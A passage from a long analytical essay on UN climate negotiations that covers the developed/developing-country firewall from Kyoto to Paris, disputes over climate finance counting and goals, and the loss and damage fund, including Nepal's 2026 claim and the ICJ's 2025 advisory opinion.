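A draft by the U.S. Department of State (1997), dated ten days before the vote, describes a position between the firewall and the Senate's demand, with an intermediate category for the most advanced developing countries, followed by a new agreement by 2005 with binding targets for everyone. So the dispute was divisible, at least on paper. South Korea, for example, might have accepted a light obligation in 1997 and a full one in 2005, while Mali waited longer. But the senators objected to the delay, and few other governments wanted the early obligations. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified US documents, describes Washington as increasingly isolated in its demand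 that China and India commit to firm targets.

At Kyoto, the developing countries did not change their position. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2017), US diplomats could either wreck the deal or accept it and hope to win over the Senate later. They accepted it. The Protocol gave the United States an emissions target of 7% below 1990 levels and set no targets for China or India. Clinton signed it but never sent it to the Senate. In 2001 President George W. Bush rejected it, objecting that it exempted most of the world and would hurt the US economy.

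Only one of the Senate's two conditions concerns the firewall. Targets for China and India would have removed that objection but left the other, so the United States might still have stayed out of a treaty without the exemption. The record does show that a treaty with the exemption had almost no chance of bringing the United States in.

### Why Argentina could not volunteer

The division also stopped Argentina, a developing country, from taking on a voluntary emissions target. Argentina announced in 1998, the year it hosted the COP in Buenos Aires, that it wanted to adopt one. Developing countries were free to take voluntary measures (Allan, *Politicization Conflicts in Global Climate Governance*), but *The institutionalization of a cleavage* (Castro and Kammerer 2021) explains that neither the Convention nor the Protocol had any provision for a non-Annex I country to adopt its own target.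 Argentina's only option was to join Annex I, which might have affected the development aid it received.

Other developing countries had reason to resist Argentina's offer to take a target, because donors and the US Senate could then ask why Brazil or South Korea had not done the same. A group-wide exemption is easier to defend while no member gives it up. The harm to other governments therefore had little to do with Argentina's emissions. Castro and Kammerer conclude that non-Annex I countries saw a threat to one member's status as a threat to them all.

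### Bali, Copenhagen and Durban

From 2007, governments negotiated on two tracks. The first, open since 2005, dealt with a second round of Kyoto targets for Annex I countries. The second, launched in Bali, was to produce a new agreement under the Convention that could include the United States and action by developing countries. The Bush administration had by then returned to the talks and wanted a flexible deal with commitments from China. A post on a Columbia Law School site suggests that the administration failed because it ran out of time and probably lacked the credibility on climate to draw other countries away from the Kyoto model.

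The two tracks let governments put off the question of who must cut. Many developing countries wanted the Kyoto track to continue because it would give rich countries new binding targets and keep developing countries exempt. Canada, Japan and Russia said they would not join a second round. They were reluctant to bind themselves while the United States stayed out and the emissions of Brazil, China and India were rising.

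These positions clashed in Copenhagen in 2009. Biniaz, in *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel?*, points out that the Senate's resolution covered every later climate agreement as well as Kyoto, and that it shaped the approach of the Clinton, Bush and Obama administrations. She told the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program that Obama's team did not want to lead others towards a treaty and then announce that the United States couldn't join. It preferred that each government decide what it could do at home and put that forward, "but not for anybody's approval". The US offer depended on a bill that had passed only the House of Representatives, so her lawyers wrote the figure as "in the range of 17%".

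Several developing countries, including China and India, made voluntary pledges of their own, and the accord included a promise of $100 billion a year in climate finance. This was the first time that the largest emitters on both sides of the firewall had offered to limit their emissions. But Milkoreit notes in *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change* that negotiators forcefully rejected this system of voluntary pledges, known as "pledge and review", in 2009 and adopted it six years later. She attributes much of the change to the United States, whose negotiators had to satisfy both domestic politics and foreign governments and could not, or would not, reconcile the two until 2015.

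In Durban in 2011, governments decided to negotiate a new agreement "applicable to all parties". The mandate did not mention CBDR, and the legal scholar Lavanya Rajamani called the outcome "the final blow to differentiation".

### What Paris gave up

The Paris Agreement kept the words "developed" and "developing" but stopped using the annexes to decide who must act on emissions. Under Article 4, each national plan is to reflect the country's responsibilities and capabilities, in the light of "different national circumstances". Biniaz explains that "if everybody can design their own target, you don't need categories". New Zealand had proposed the Agreement's mix of binding procedures and non-binding targets.

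| Agreement | Who has an aim or target | Who sets the figure | Is the figure binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention, 1992 | Annex I | The treaty, as one shared aim | No |
| Kyoto, 1997 | Annex I | Negotiators, country by country | Yes |
| Copenhagen and Cancún, 2009–10 | Both groups, on somewhat different terms | Each government | No |
| Paris, 2015 | Every party | Each government | No |

The deadlock lasted twenty years and eight months if counted from the Berlin Mandate in April 1995 to the adoption of the Paris Agreement in December 2015, or eight years if counted from Bali, when governments began to negotiate a successor to the Kyoto Protocol that would include all countries. China and India made their first pledges fourteen years after Berlin.

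The longest count overstates the delay because it includes years before Kyoto's first commitment period ended in 2012, when governments knew they were unlikely to revise the system. Kyoto's targets also applied to some industrial countries while the argument went on. But the firewall postponed any limit on the countries whose emissions were growing fastest.

To end the dispute, the parties stopped negotiating one another's targets and making them binding. It was fairly easy to establish whether Canada had met its Kyoto obligation, but whether a country's plan is adequate under Paris is a political judgement. *The Paris agreement got the logic of climate action all wrong*, a 2017 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, complained that no standards governed the pledges, which "could promise great achievements or nothing at all", and that governments would face no consequences for missing them.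 That is a little too harsh, since each new plan must go beyond the last, but the main complaint is accurate.

Biniaz replies that critics should compare Paris with treaties that governments would have joined. She thinks the EU would have accepted binding, negotiated targets and that the United States and China would not. If she is right, Paris is not a case of thinning, because no stronger text covering the main emitters was available. Her answer also weakens the idea that the firewall alone kept binding targets out of the treaty, since the United States, like most developing countries, was unwilling to negotiate its targets.

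### Did the lists themselves divide the parties?

Rich and poor countries might have opposed each other in much the same way without the two lists. Castro and Kammerer tried to separate the effect of the lists from the effect of differences between countries.

Four coders read the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's daily summaries of every UNFCCC session from 1995 to 2013. They recorded each time one country or coalition responded to another, and marked the response as cooperative (supporting, agreeing, speaking on the other's behalf) or conflictual (opposing, criticising, delaying). In November 1999, for example, the EU suggested a way of bringing all countries under emission limits after the Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period, and China and India replied that Annex I countries had the main responsibility. The coders recorded China and India as opposing the EU and agreeing with each other,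 on the topic of mitigation. When the coders worked on the same passages separately, they almost always agreed.

This produced 62,097 events, about five in six of them cooperative. The main analysis used 58,461, because data on some countries were missing. Castro and Kammerer then estimated the probability that an exchange was cooperative, based on which countries were involved. They controlled for the countries' income, emissions per person, population, vulnerability to climate change, democracy and fossil fuel revenue. They also controlled for trade, aid, shared membership of smaller coalitions and how the two countries had treated each other in the past.

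Two countries on the same side of the divide were 7 to 27 per cent more likely to cooperate than two countries on opposite sides, depending on the group and the topic. The table gives the odds of a cooperative exchange, meaning the number of friendly exchanges for each hostile one, relative to a pair from opposite sides discussing the same topic. The figures follow from the coefficients of the fuller model.

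| Pair of countries | Mitigation commitments | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Two non-Annex I countries | 12 times | 2.4 times |
| Two Annex I countries | 2.2 times | 1.6 times |

If an Annex I country and a non-Annex I country agree in 70% of their exchanges about emission cuts, twelve times the odds would mean that two non-Annex I countries agree in about 97% of theirs.

Castro and Kammerer tested two explanations for how membership of a list might affect cooperation. Delegates who meet year after year might develop a shared identity, or one group might share a material interest in defending its privilege. If the interest matters, countries should cooperate most when the privilege is under discussion. Non-Annex I countries did cooperate more on mitigation than on other topics, although they range from Chad to Singapore and are far more varied than Annex I countries. If identity matters,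 the effect should grow over time, but cooperation and conflict rose and fell with events such as the Copenhagen conference, with no steady trend within either group.

Annex I countries, by contrast, were split over mitigation. The EU favoured binding targets, while a US-led group wanted to abolish them or extend them to large developing emitters. The finding about privilege therefore applies only to the countries that had a privilege to protect.

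The causal estimate depends on having controlled for everything else that might make two countries agree, because nobody can observe climate talks without the annexes. Castro and Kammerer checked how strong an overlooked factor would have to be to overturn the result. A factor ten times as strong as belonging to the same coalition would reverse the effect for pairs of Annex I countries but barely change it for pairs of non-Annex I countries.

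A harder problem is that non-Annex I is nearly the same set of countries as the G77 and China, which had negotiated together in the UN long before there was a climate treaty. When Castro and Kammerer counted the G77 as a coalition like any other, the odds for two non-Annex I countries discussing mitigation fell from about 12 times those of a mixed pair to about 9, which is still a large effect. But the data begin three years after the lists, and poor countries would have had a reason to oppose limits on their emissions even without Annex I. The study is better evidence that a material interest held the group together than that the lists created that interest. The test of identity has a similar gap, since solidarity that was complete by 1995 would not have grown afterwards.

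The study also covers only what delegates said in open meetings, because the Bulletin does not attribute statements made behind closed doors, where negotiators settle many of the hardest points. Castro and Kammerer infer from the public split that the lists contributed to the long stalemate. That is plausible, and Argentina's case supports it, but they did not measure delay.

### Exceptions before Paris

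*Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime* disputes the usual account that the system was rigid until the Paris Agreement. The Convention already let the least developed countries report when they chose, and gave the formerly communist states some flexibility over how they met their commitments. Kyoto went further by setting a separate emissions target for each industrial country, from an 8% cut for the European Community to a 10% increase for Iceland. Once industrial countries such as Iceland and Denmark could have different targets, it became harder to justify giving the same exemption to developing countries as different as Singapore and Botswana.

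Governments also made individual exceptions. Turkey wanted to leave both annexes, but in 1997 the EU and Australia objected that it should first show willingness to take on obligations. The parties' 2001 conference removed Turkey from Annex II, kept it on Annex I and recognised its "special circumstances". The same conference allowed very small economies to leave some industrial emissions out of their Kyoto totals, a rule Iceland had requested because a single new plant could push it over its target. When South Korea joined the OECD in 1996, it accepted an implicit duty to do more but stayed outside Annex I.

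These episodes make the turn to self-chosen targets look less sudden. They are weaker evidence that the dispute over who must cut emissions was easing, because Turkey and Iceland were both already on Annex I and were asking to do less. The parties made no such exception for Argentina, a developing country that wanted to do more. The rules became more flexible for Annex I countries well before the division between them and developing countries changed.

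### Whether poor countries would have joined without it

The case for differentiation is that developing countries would have stayed away from a treaty that treated everyone alike. The evidence is fairly good for a treaty with binding cuts. Developing countries refused such cuts in Berlin and again in Kyoto, despite direct pressure from the United States, and most still would not negotiate their targets before Paris. Castro and Kammerer accept that some differentiation may be necessary to get an agreement. They contrast the climate lists with the Montreal Protocol, which gave developing countries extra time but did not exempt them.

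The exemption kept China and India in Kyoto, but it also gave the US Senate a reason to keep the United States out. Biniaz's judgement about 2015 may also hold for 1997. If so, no treaty with binding targets could have included both the United States and China, however it divided countries into lists.

The parties might have been able to differentiate without fixing the groups. Castro and Kammerer recommend clear criteria and rules for graduation, so that a country takes on more once it passes, say, a given income per person. Such a rule would have removed Argentina's problem, because a country moving up would have set no precedent for those still below the line. But it would have been hard to add later. In 1997, when the EU argued that all OECD members should take on commitments, Mexico rejected any link between its OECD membership and its duties under the Convention. Governments would probably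 have accepted a graduation rule most easily in 1992, when Annex I set only a non-binding aim and a country had much less to lose by ending up on it.

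## Climate finance as a condition for emission cuts

The parties to the Paris Agreement stopped using the annexes to decide who must cut emissions, but they kept the division between developed and developing countries for finance, without listing which countries are developed. Under Article 9.1, developed countries "shall provide" finance, generally taken by governments to mean public money, to developing ones. Article 9.2 lets other countries contribute voluntarily, and Article 9.3 covers money that developed countries mobilise from elsewhere, such as private investment.

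### How each side can hold up the other

Many developing countries set two targets in their national climate plans: a cut they will make on their own and a deeper one that depends on foreign support. They also raise this condition in the negotiations. The treaty's technical bodies meet in Bonn every June to prepare for the year-end COP. At the 2026 session, the Philippines, speaking for the G77 and China, complained of a "persistent gap" between the climate action the parties had called for in 2023 and the support on offer (Gabbatiss and Lempriere 2026, *Bonn climate talks*).

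Donors also set conditions, such as the EU's demand at Belém for progress on mitigation in return for adaptation finance. Free Malaysia Today's *Rich nations topped US$100bil climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024* (2026) reports that Western governments want countries that have grown rich since 1992, such as China and Saudi Arabia, to start contributing.

Linking emission cuts to money can delay agreement on both. A COP could settle them in one exchange, but it decides by consensus, so each side can block the text the other wants, and neither gains by conceding first. Suppose the EU wants a text on coal and the African Group wants one on money for sea walls. If the African Group accepts the coal text on Tuesday, it has nothing left to withhold when the finance text comes up on Thursday. So it waits, the EU waits too, and both texts are still unfinished on the last night. The conference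 president can then offer them as a package, but any government that dislikes half of the package can block all of it.

A government can also press for climate finance without wanting the money itself. The Like-Minded Developing Countries, who have led the recent disputes over Article 9.1, include Saudi Arabia as well as China, India and Egypt, according to Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site. Saudi Arabia is too rich to qualify for ordinary development aid. In Bonn in 2026 it spoke for the group in talks on carrying out the 2023 decision, which includes the call to move away from fossil fuels, and described those talks as "a non-prescriptive space with a focus on finance". When Colombia pointed out that the closing summary left out fossil fuels, Saudi Arabia warned against "cherry-picking". Discussing finance leaves delegates less time to discuss oil, but an observer cannot easily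 tell whether a government is using finance as a delaying tactic or supporting poorer members of the group.

### From $100 billion to $300 billion

In Copenhagen in 2009, developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020, and the parties later extended the goal to 2025. Donors reported only $83.3 billion in 2020 and $89.6 billion in 2021, according to Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues (2026) in *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update*, written for the charity Oxfam. The OECD, which has tracked the goal since 2015, judged in *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013-2022* (2024) that donors first met it in 2022, two years late, with $115.9 billion. The total rose to $132.8 billion in 2023 and $136.7 billion in 2024, according to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026).

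The reported totals for 2020 to 2024 add up to $558 billion, which is more than five payments of $100 billion. Donors' later surpluses were about three times the early shortfall of $27 billion, but a government that had planned to start a sea wall in 2020 could not pay for it with money that arrived in 2024.

The parties began work on a successor goal in Glasgow in 2021 and had to settle it in Baku in 2024. According to CarbonCopy's *X marks the spot*, successive drafts in Baku still had an X in place of the sum, and the figure emerged only in the last couple of days. The BBC's *Huge deal struck but is it enough?* describes developing countries' resentment at how long rich governments waited to reveal their offer. The delay fits bargaining models in which neither side knows the other's limit.

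On the final Saturday, the least developed countries and the small island states walked out of consultations. They complained of a lack of transparency and a finance draft that ignored their main requests, according to Climate Analytics (2024), a research institute that has long advised both groups. The conference's president, Mukhtar Babayev, gavelled the finance goal through at nearly 3 a.m. on Sunday, about 33 hours after the conference was due to close, according to the Daily Times' *At climate talks, painstaking diplomacy and then anger*. The Cyprus Mail's *Developing world wanted rich nations to commit more funding* (2024) reports that he did so before critics had time to object. Once the deal had passed, India's delegate, Chandni Raina, called the sum "paltry" and the document "little more than an optical illusion". Cuba, Chile and Switzerland also complained.

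The parties had set a goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, "from a wide variety of sources", with developed countries "taking the lead". They also called on "all actors" to raise the total to $1.3 trillion. They did not say what share of the $300 billion developed countries must provide themselves. Kowalzig and colleagues add that it is unclear whether money that developing countries volunteer to one another counts toward the goal or comes on top of it. The vague wording thinned the agreement and let the parties adopt a large number only a day and a half late, but they have argued since then about what the number means.

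### Tripling an unknown amount

A year later, at Belém, the parties made an even vaguer promise, calling for "efforts to at least triple adaptation finance" by 2035 without saying which year's total to triple, who should pay or what kinds of money would count. Earlier drafts had named 2025 as the starting point. In Glasgow the parties had urged developed countries to double adaptation finance from its 2019 level by 2025, to about $40 billion a year, so many developing countries take the new target to be $120 billion a year.

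The target for adaptation finance depends on the baseline used. According to Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024*, adaptation finance was $34.7 billion in 2024, and donors needed another $5.8 billion in 2025 to double the 2019 level. These figures imply that the 2019 level was about $20 billion.

| Starting point | Amount ($ billion a year) | Three times that amount |
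|---|---|---|
| Actual level in 2019 | 20 | 61 |
| Actual level in 2024 | 35 | 104 |
| Glasgow goal for 2025 | 40 | 120 |

The choice of year is therefore worth up to $59 billion annually, more than donors have ever reported for adaptation in a single year. Even the highest target would leave a large gap. During the Antalya conference, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that tripled adaptation funding would meet less than a third of vulnerable countries' needs, UN News reported.

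In Antalya the G77 and China asked the parties to fix a baseline and a path to the target, because developing countries could not plan without them. Developed countries proposed a "no text" option, under which the adaptation decision would not mention the money. *Parties clash over adaptation finance re* (Hong, 2026), written for the Third World Network, gives the most detailed account of the dispute, though from a position close to the G77's. The African Group listed what the parties still had to settle, including the base year, the role of private money, the treatment of loans and how much development-bank lending to credit to developed countries. It proposed a technical paper and a workshop in June 2027, so under its plan governments would have discussed which finance to count some nineteen months after promising to triple it.

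The parties left the $120 billion target undecided, and Carbon Brief lists this among developing countries' main complaints at the close. Donors had some reason to avoid a figure, since most had not yet told their own parliaments what they would spend after 2025, and everyone would have judged their budgets against a number in a COP decision.

### One year's finance, counted several ways

Kowalzig and colleagues point out that governments have never agreed on what finance counts towards either goal. The total for 2024 varies considerably with the definition used.

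The OECD's figure of $136.7 billion has four parts: public money that developed countries provide directly, their share of what development banks and climate funds provide, export credits, and private investment that public money helped mobilise. The OECD counts loans at face value, so a $100 million loan counts as much as a $100 million grant. Loans made up 67% of public climate finance in 2024, according to Free Malaysia Today.

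Critics would count only a loan's grant equivalent, which is the amount lent minus what the repayments are worth today. Suppose a donor lends $100 million for ten years at 2% interest, when its own cost of borrowing plus an allowance for default risk is 4%. The ten yearly interest payments of $2 million are worth about $16 million today, and the $100 million due at the end is worth about $68 million. The donor therefore gives up roughly $16 million but records $100 million in its climate accounts. Some lenders give up nothing, and the Oxfam team estimates that the World Bank's main lending arm could expect a small profit on its ordinary climate loans in 2024.

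Countries also disagree about private money, which came to $30.5 billion in 2024, a third more than the year before, according to the OECD. Developed countries say that tight budgets force them to rely on it. Developing countries answer that adaptation rarely attracts private investors, because projects such as sea walls earn no revenue. Total climate finance rose, but the public money that donors provide directly, the part that most resembles an Article 9.1 payment, fell from $50.2 billion to $43.9 billion, according to Argus Media's *Rich nations beat $100bn climate finance goal in 2023-4* (2026).

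Donors also decide how much of an ordinary aid project to label as climate finance. If climate is only a secondary aim, they report anywhere from 30% to 100% of the cost. For a $100 million road with better drainage, Canada, which uses the lowest rate, could thus report $30 million, while a donor using the highest rate could report the full $100 million. Critics see the higher figure as relabelled development aid.

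The last question is whose money counts. Developing countries also own shares in the development banks, so the OECD leaves out the part of the banks' lending that it attributes to them. The OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013-2024* puts that part at $20.8 billion in 2024, plus $6.6 billion of private investment that came with it. The Baku goal, however, counts all finance through the development banks.

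| How to count 2024 | Total ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| OECD method for the $100 billion goal | 136.7 |
| The same, without private investment | 106.2 |
| OECD method, plus all development-bank finance | 157.5 |
| The same, plus the private investment that came with it | 164.1 |
| Oxfam's estimate of what donors gave up | 32.5–44.5 |

The highest total for the same projects in the same year is about five times the lowest. The new rule on development banks raises progress toward the $300 billion goal from 46% to between 53% and 55%, without any government spending more.

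Kowalzig and colleagues accept that the OECD follows the rules donors agreed for the $100 billion goal, but they measure the cost to the donor instead. Their estimate is probably somewhat low, because they count guarantees and share purchases as zero on the ground that the returns are unpredictable, and governments do sometimes have to pay out on loan guarantees. But no plausible correction would close a gap of more than $90 billion. A donor can truthfully report that it has beaten its target while a recipient truthfully replies that it has received about a third of the money. Because donors and recipients have not agreed on a rule for counting it, neither can show that the other is wrong, and they argue the point again at the next session.

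### What finance disputes have held up

Disputes over finance delayed talks most clearly in Bonn in June 2025, at the first session after Baku. Just before it opened, Bolivia asked on behalf of the Like-Minded Developing Countries for two new agenda items, one on how developed countries were carrying out Article 9.1 and one on trade measures such as the EU's carbon border levy. Developed countries did not want to reopen finance so soon. Formal negotiations on every subject had to wait for an agenda. The parties adopted the agendas on the second day of the eleven-day session, after what the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, put at 30 hours of negotiation. The settlement was modest. The chairs promised consultations on Article 9.1 and added a footnote about trade, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Bonn Climate Change Conference* (2025). Because trade was also in dispute, finance cannot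 account for all 30 hours.

At Belém five months later, the Brazilian presidency avoided a repeat by taking the same two subjects into its own consultations. The parties then agreed on a two-year work programme on climate finance, "including on Article 9.1" in the context of Article 9 as a whole. Developing countries had wanted a programme on Article 9.1 alone. The wording let each side describe the compromise in its own way, and both did so at three workshops in Bonn in 2026, where the G77 and China rejected the proposed work plan. That session had opened smoothly, but the dispute continued in the workshops.

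Palmuu (2026) writes in *Climate finance work programme successfully secured over 2027-2028*, another Third World Network report, that developed countries resisted putting the programme on the agenda in Antalya, and that Switzerland, New Zealand and the EU proposed on 16 November to have no decision on it. The parties eventually agreed to discuss it at the COPs of 2027 and 2028, although the G77 had argued that the two years began at Belém and should end in 2027. Governments that asked for an agenda item in June 2025 will therefore finish discussing the subject in November 2028 at the earliest, and the decision does not oblige them to agree on anything by then.

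A finance dispute also held up a separate item in Bonn in June 2026, the global goal on adaptation, which is a framework for measuring how well countries are preparing for climate change. Developing countries wanted the text to mention the promise to triple adaptation finance, arguing that they could not carry out the framework without money. Canada, Norway and Japan were among those opposed. Donors also objected to mentioning Article 9.1 in a related plan, arguing that finance belonged under other agenda items. The final draft was entirely in square brackets, and under rule 16 the item passed to Antalya, a delay of five months. Another obstacle was a disagreement over whether experts or government representatives should run a task force on indicators, in which Brazil sided with the EU against other developing countries.

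A dispute over the old annexes caused a smaller delay at the same session. The Adaptation Fund, which pays for projects in developing countries, is moving from the Kyoto Protocol to the Paris Agreement, after which it can receive 5% of the revenue from a new carbon market. Its board has seats for Annex I and non-Annex I members, terms that the Paris Agreement does not use. Some governments feared that changing these terms would let others reclassify the wealthier developing countries as developed. The parties postponed the question to Antalya. The dispute over who might one day have to pay was delaying money for countries that had no part in it.

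### Demands for money or doubts about payment

On one reading of this record, developing countries slowed the talks by asking for money. They blocked an agenda for 30 hours, seven months after accepting a new finance goal, and they have raised the same demand in discussions of adaptation, emission cuts and trade. Donors can point out that they had already beaten the old goal by a growing margin when the Like-Minded group reopened the subject. They can also say that linking every topic to finance gives them a reason to be cautious in every discussion, since developing countries will use any wording conceded in one to support claims in another.

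The other reading is that donors slowed the talks by paying late and promising vaguely. They missed the goal for two years, then replaced it with one that has no agreed payer. The first official check on the new goal is not due until 2028. There is also good reason to doubt future payment. Gabbatiss (2026) reports in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* that most donors' multi-year pledges expired in 2025, and that by November 2026 only five countries had announced new ones, with the United Kingdom the only major donor among them. Public finance pledged for the next few years came to $11.7 billion a year, down from about $40 billion. Payments could differ from pledges, and Germany, France and Japan may still announce theirs. But what donors paid directly in 2024 was close to what they had promised.

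The two readings lead to opposite advice for treaty drafters. If demands for money cause the delay, negotiators should keep money out of the treaty. If the cause is doubt about whether the money will be paid, they should settle the sum, the payers and the counting rules before they promise anything.

The record does not allow a clean test, because donors have never paid on time under rules that both sides accepted, but the subject of each dispute is some help. In Baku the parties fought over the size of the sum, which fits the first reading. The requests in Bonn in 2025 and 2026 were mostly about how donors would carry out an existing duty and what an earlier promise would amount to. Raman (2026) reports in *Climate Finance Work Programme must focus on implementing article 9.1* that the G77 and China, in Antalya, described Article 9.1 as a legal obligation and asked developed countries to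 agree on how to share it among themselves. A firmer goal in Baku would have left less to ask for later, but it might have taken longer to negotiate or been impossible, so the time lost in Bonn was partly negotiating time that the parties had postponed.

These disputes mostly delayed talks about money and adaptation. It is harder to show that they delayed emission cuts. At Belém, despite the EU's offer, the parties adopted the call to triple adaptation finance but no text on fossil fuels. In Antalya, according to Chatterjee and Kung, many developing countries were ready to accept a pact they considered weak on finance, but it failed over fossil fuels. More money might have won over poorer governments that had doubts about the fossil fuel wording. But it would have been little incentive for Saudi Arabia, whose objection could be enough to block an agreement because the parties decide by consensus.

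## Loss and damage and the dispute over liability

Since 1991, small island states have asked for payment for loss and damage, the harm that neither emission cuts nor adaptation prevents. The parties established a fund in 2022, after agreeing that it would involve no liability. By late September 2026, the fund had not paid any country struck by a disaster.

### Why compensation is harder to bargain over than aid

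Suppose Germany sends Nepal $50 million after a flood. If the money is aid, Germany chose the amount, can send less next year and owes nothing to Pakistan. If it is compensation, Germany has accepted that it wronged Nepal and that the payment should match the damage. Pakistan can then make the same claim after its own floods.

Liability is harder to split than a sum of money. Compensation also has no natural ceiling, because it depends on the damage, which grows as the planet warms. Developing-country members of the loss and damage fund's board put the economic damage at around $395 billion in 2025, according to Scoop's *Developing Countries Decry "Problematic" Loss And Damage Finance Gap*. That is more than the entire Baku finance goal for 2035, and it illustrates how moral claims can exceed the surplus an agreement creates.

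Claimants could also use an admission in a treaty as evidence in court. They would still have to prove that a particular state caused a particular loss, so the admission might help them little. But a government's lawyers have good reason to object to even a small chance of an open-ended bill.

### From an insurance pool to the Warsaw mechanism

In 1991, while governments were negotiating the Convention, Vanuatu proposed an international insurance pool on behalf of the small island states. Industrialised countries would have had to fund it, with half the cost divided in proportion to their national income and half in proportion to their carbon dioxide emissions. A country with 30% of the group's income and 40% of its emissions would have paid 35% of the cost. The pool would have compensated low-lying countries once sea level rise passed an agreed point, so they would not have had to prove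 who was at fault.

But the payments would have been compulsory and partly based on emissions, which made them look much like damages. The parties left the pool out of the Convention and kept only a mention of insurance in Article 4.8, as one of the actions they would consider for vulnerable countries.

The next institutional step came 22 years later, at the 2013 conference in Warsaw. Typhoon Haiyan had killed thousands of people in the Philippines days before the conference opened, and G77 delegates walked out of a negotiating session on loss and damage. The parties then created the Warsaw International Mechanism, whose committee gathers knowledge, coordinates work and promotes support. The mechanism had no money to pay out, which made it easier for donors to accept. Donors also got it placed under the existing framework for adaptation, although the island states wanted loss and damage treated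 separately.

### The liability exclusion

The island states won a separate article on loss and damage in the 2015 Paris Agreement. In Article 8, the parties recognise the importance of "averting, minimizing and addressing loss and damage" and say they should work on it cooperatively. The United States would accept the article only with a disclaimer, so the parties agreed in paragraph 51 of the accompanying decision that Article 8 "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation".

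The trade worked because each side got what mattered most to it. The exclusion covers only claims based on Article 8 and does not mention claims under other international law. Several Pacific states, including the Marshall Islands and Tuvalu, declared when they joined the treaty that they were not giving up any rights under that law.

In 2019 the parties set up the Santiago Network, which connects countries with technical help, such as experts who can assess damage after a cyclone, but they still had to settle the question of money. In Glasgow in 2021 the G77 and China asked for a funding facility, but donors agreed only to a three-year dialogue.

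### How voluntary payments replaced liability

Governments first put funding for loss and damage on a COP's agenda in 2022, at Sharm el-Sheikh, on the recorded understanding that the outcome would not involve liability or compensation. Pakistan, much of which had flooded that summer, was chairing the G77. The EU had resisted a new fund, but late in the conference it offered to accept one for the most vulnerable countries if more governments contributed and the parties strengthened their text on emissions. The United States dropped its opposition within days. The parties agreed to create the fund, but the EU got little of what it wanted on emissions.

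A committee worked out the fund's details in 2023, and governments approved them on the opening day of the Dubai conference. They urged developed countries to provide support and encouraged others to do so "on a voluntary basis". According to Climate Funds Update (2026), the Dubai decision made all contributions voluntary and did not settle how the fund would raise enough money.

| | Island states' proposal, 1991 | The fund, 2023 |
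|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Industrialised countries, by obligation | Any government that volunteers |
| How much each pays | A share based on income and emissions | Whatever it pledges |
| What leads to a payment | Sea level rise past an agreed point | The board's approval of a request |

The change removed each of the donors' main objections. A government could now contribute without admitting fault or setting a legal precedent, and it could decide the most it would give. But the claimants lost any means of making a government pay. The original proposal had been delayed by more than thirty years and severely weakened.

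### What donors have paid

Governments pledged $661 million in Dubai. Later pledges have been small, and payments have lagged.

| Date | Pledged ($ million) | Money received or available ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Almost 800 | 321 |
| July 2025 | 789 | 348 |
| Mid-2026 | 822 | 474 |

The April figures come from Eco-Business' *Concerns emerge over scaled down loss and damage fund*, which also reports that board members from rich countries cut the fund's start-up budget from about $300 million to $250 million. *Loss & Damage Fund* (Palmuu, 2026), another Third World Network report, has the latest available figures. As of 7 July 2026, donors had not signed agreements for $197 million of their pledges and had not delivered another $128 million that they had signed for, together about 40% of everything pledged.

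The loss and damage fund's board had received 176 requests worth $2.8 billion. At its July meeting, it raised the amount set aside for them to $342 million, about one-eighth of the total requested. Its co-chairs warned that the fund could run out of money by the end of 2027, and the first formal round of new contributions will not start before 2027. The requests understate the losses because applicants can ask for at most $20 million per project.

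Board members also argued over the draft fundraising strategy, which referred to "encouraging" new contributions. Developing countries wanted "urging", a word governments had already used in Dubai, and developed countries resisted the change. Developing countries got the change, but donors refused to hold a pledging event in 2026. Saudi Arabia led the push for language pointing to developed countries' legal obligations.

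### Nepal's claim

On 26 August 2026 a mass of rock and ice collapsed in the Himalayas and sent floods through Nepal that killed more than 1,400 people. Awale's *Not the best climate for climate finance* reports that two ministers wrote to the fund five days later asking for urgent help. The government later requested $20 million, the maximum for one project. Carbon Brief's *Nepal’s $20m ‘loss-and-damage’ claim only covers 0.7% of flood costs* (2026) compared this with the government's estimate of $2.7 billion in damage and economic losses. Nepal estimated that recovery and reconstruction would cost a further $4.8 billion.

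On 22 October, 57 days after the flood, the board held an emergency meeting and provisionally set aside $21.6 million, the fund's first award. The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal’s historic loss and damage allocation falls short of its needs* (2026) calculated that this was less than 0.5% of the recovery costs, using a slightly lower estimate of $4.7 billion. Ordinary disaster relief had already brought in nearly five times as much by the end of September, when Nepal had received about $102 million from domestic and international donors, according to ABC News' *UN climate fund promises just $20 million for Nepal flood recovery* (2026).

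One of Nepal's climate negotiators told Carbon Brief that the request was for "rapid response", so the comparison with reconstruction is a little unfair to the fund. But the board approved the payment eight weeks after the disaster, which is slow for a rapid response.

### What the International Court of Justice decided

Vanuatu, which had presented the insurance proposal in 1991, also led the campaign for an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court. In 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the court what states must do about climate change and what legal consequences they face if they fail. The judges answered unanimously on 23 July 2025.

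In its 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found that states have duties under general international law as well as under the climate treaties, including a duty to cooperate. On sea level rise, it wrote that cooperation "is not a matter of choice for States but a legal obligation". It also applied the ordinary rules on state responsibility to loss and damage, so paragraph 51 of the decision adopting the Paris Agreement does not prevent claims against a state under other law. A state that leaves the treaties, as the United States is doing, would still have duties under customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

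A state commits a wrong by breaching a duty, for instance by failing to regulate companies, and not simply by emitting greenhouse gases, according to a summary by the American Society of International Law. It may be responsible for granting exploration licences or subsidising fossil fuels. A claimant can establish responsibility without proving that the breach caused a particular loss, but must prove this to obtain reparation. According to HSF Kramer's *Defining state obligations in a warming world*, a law firm's analysis, the judges refused to presume causation or to call it impossible to prove. They required a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the damage.

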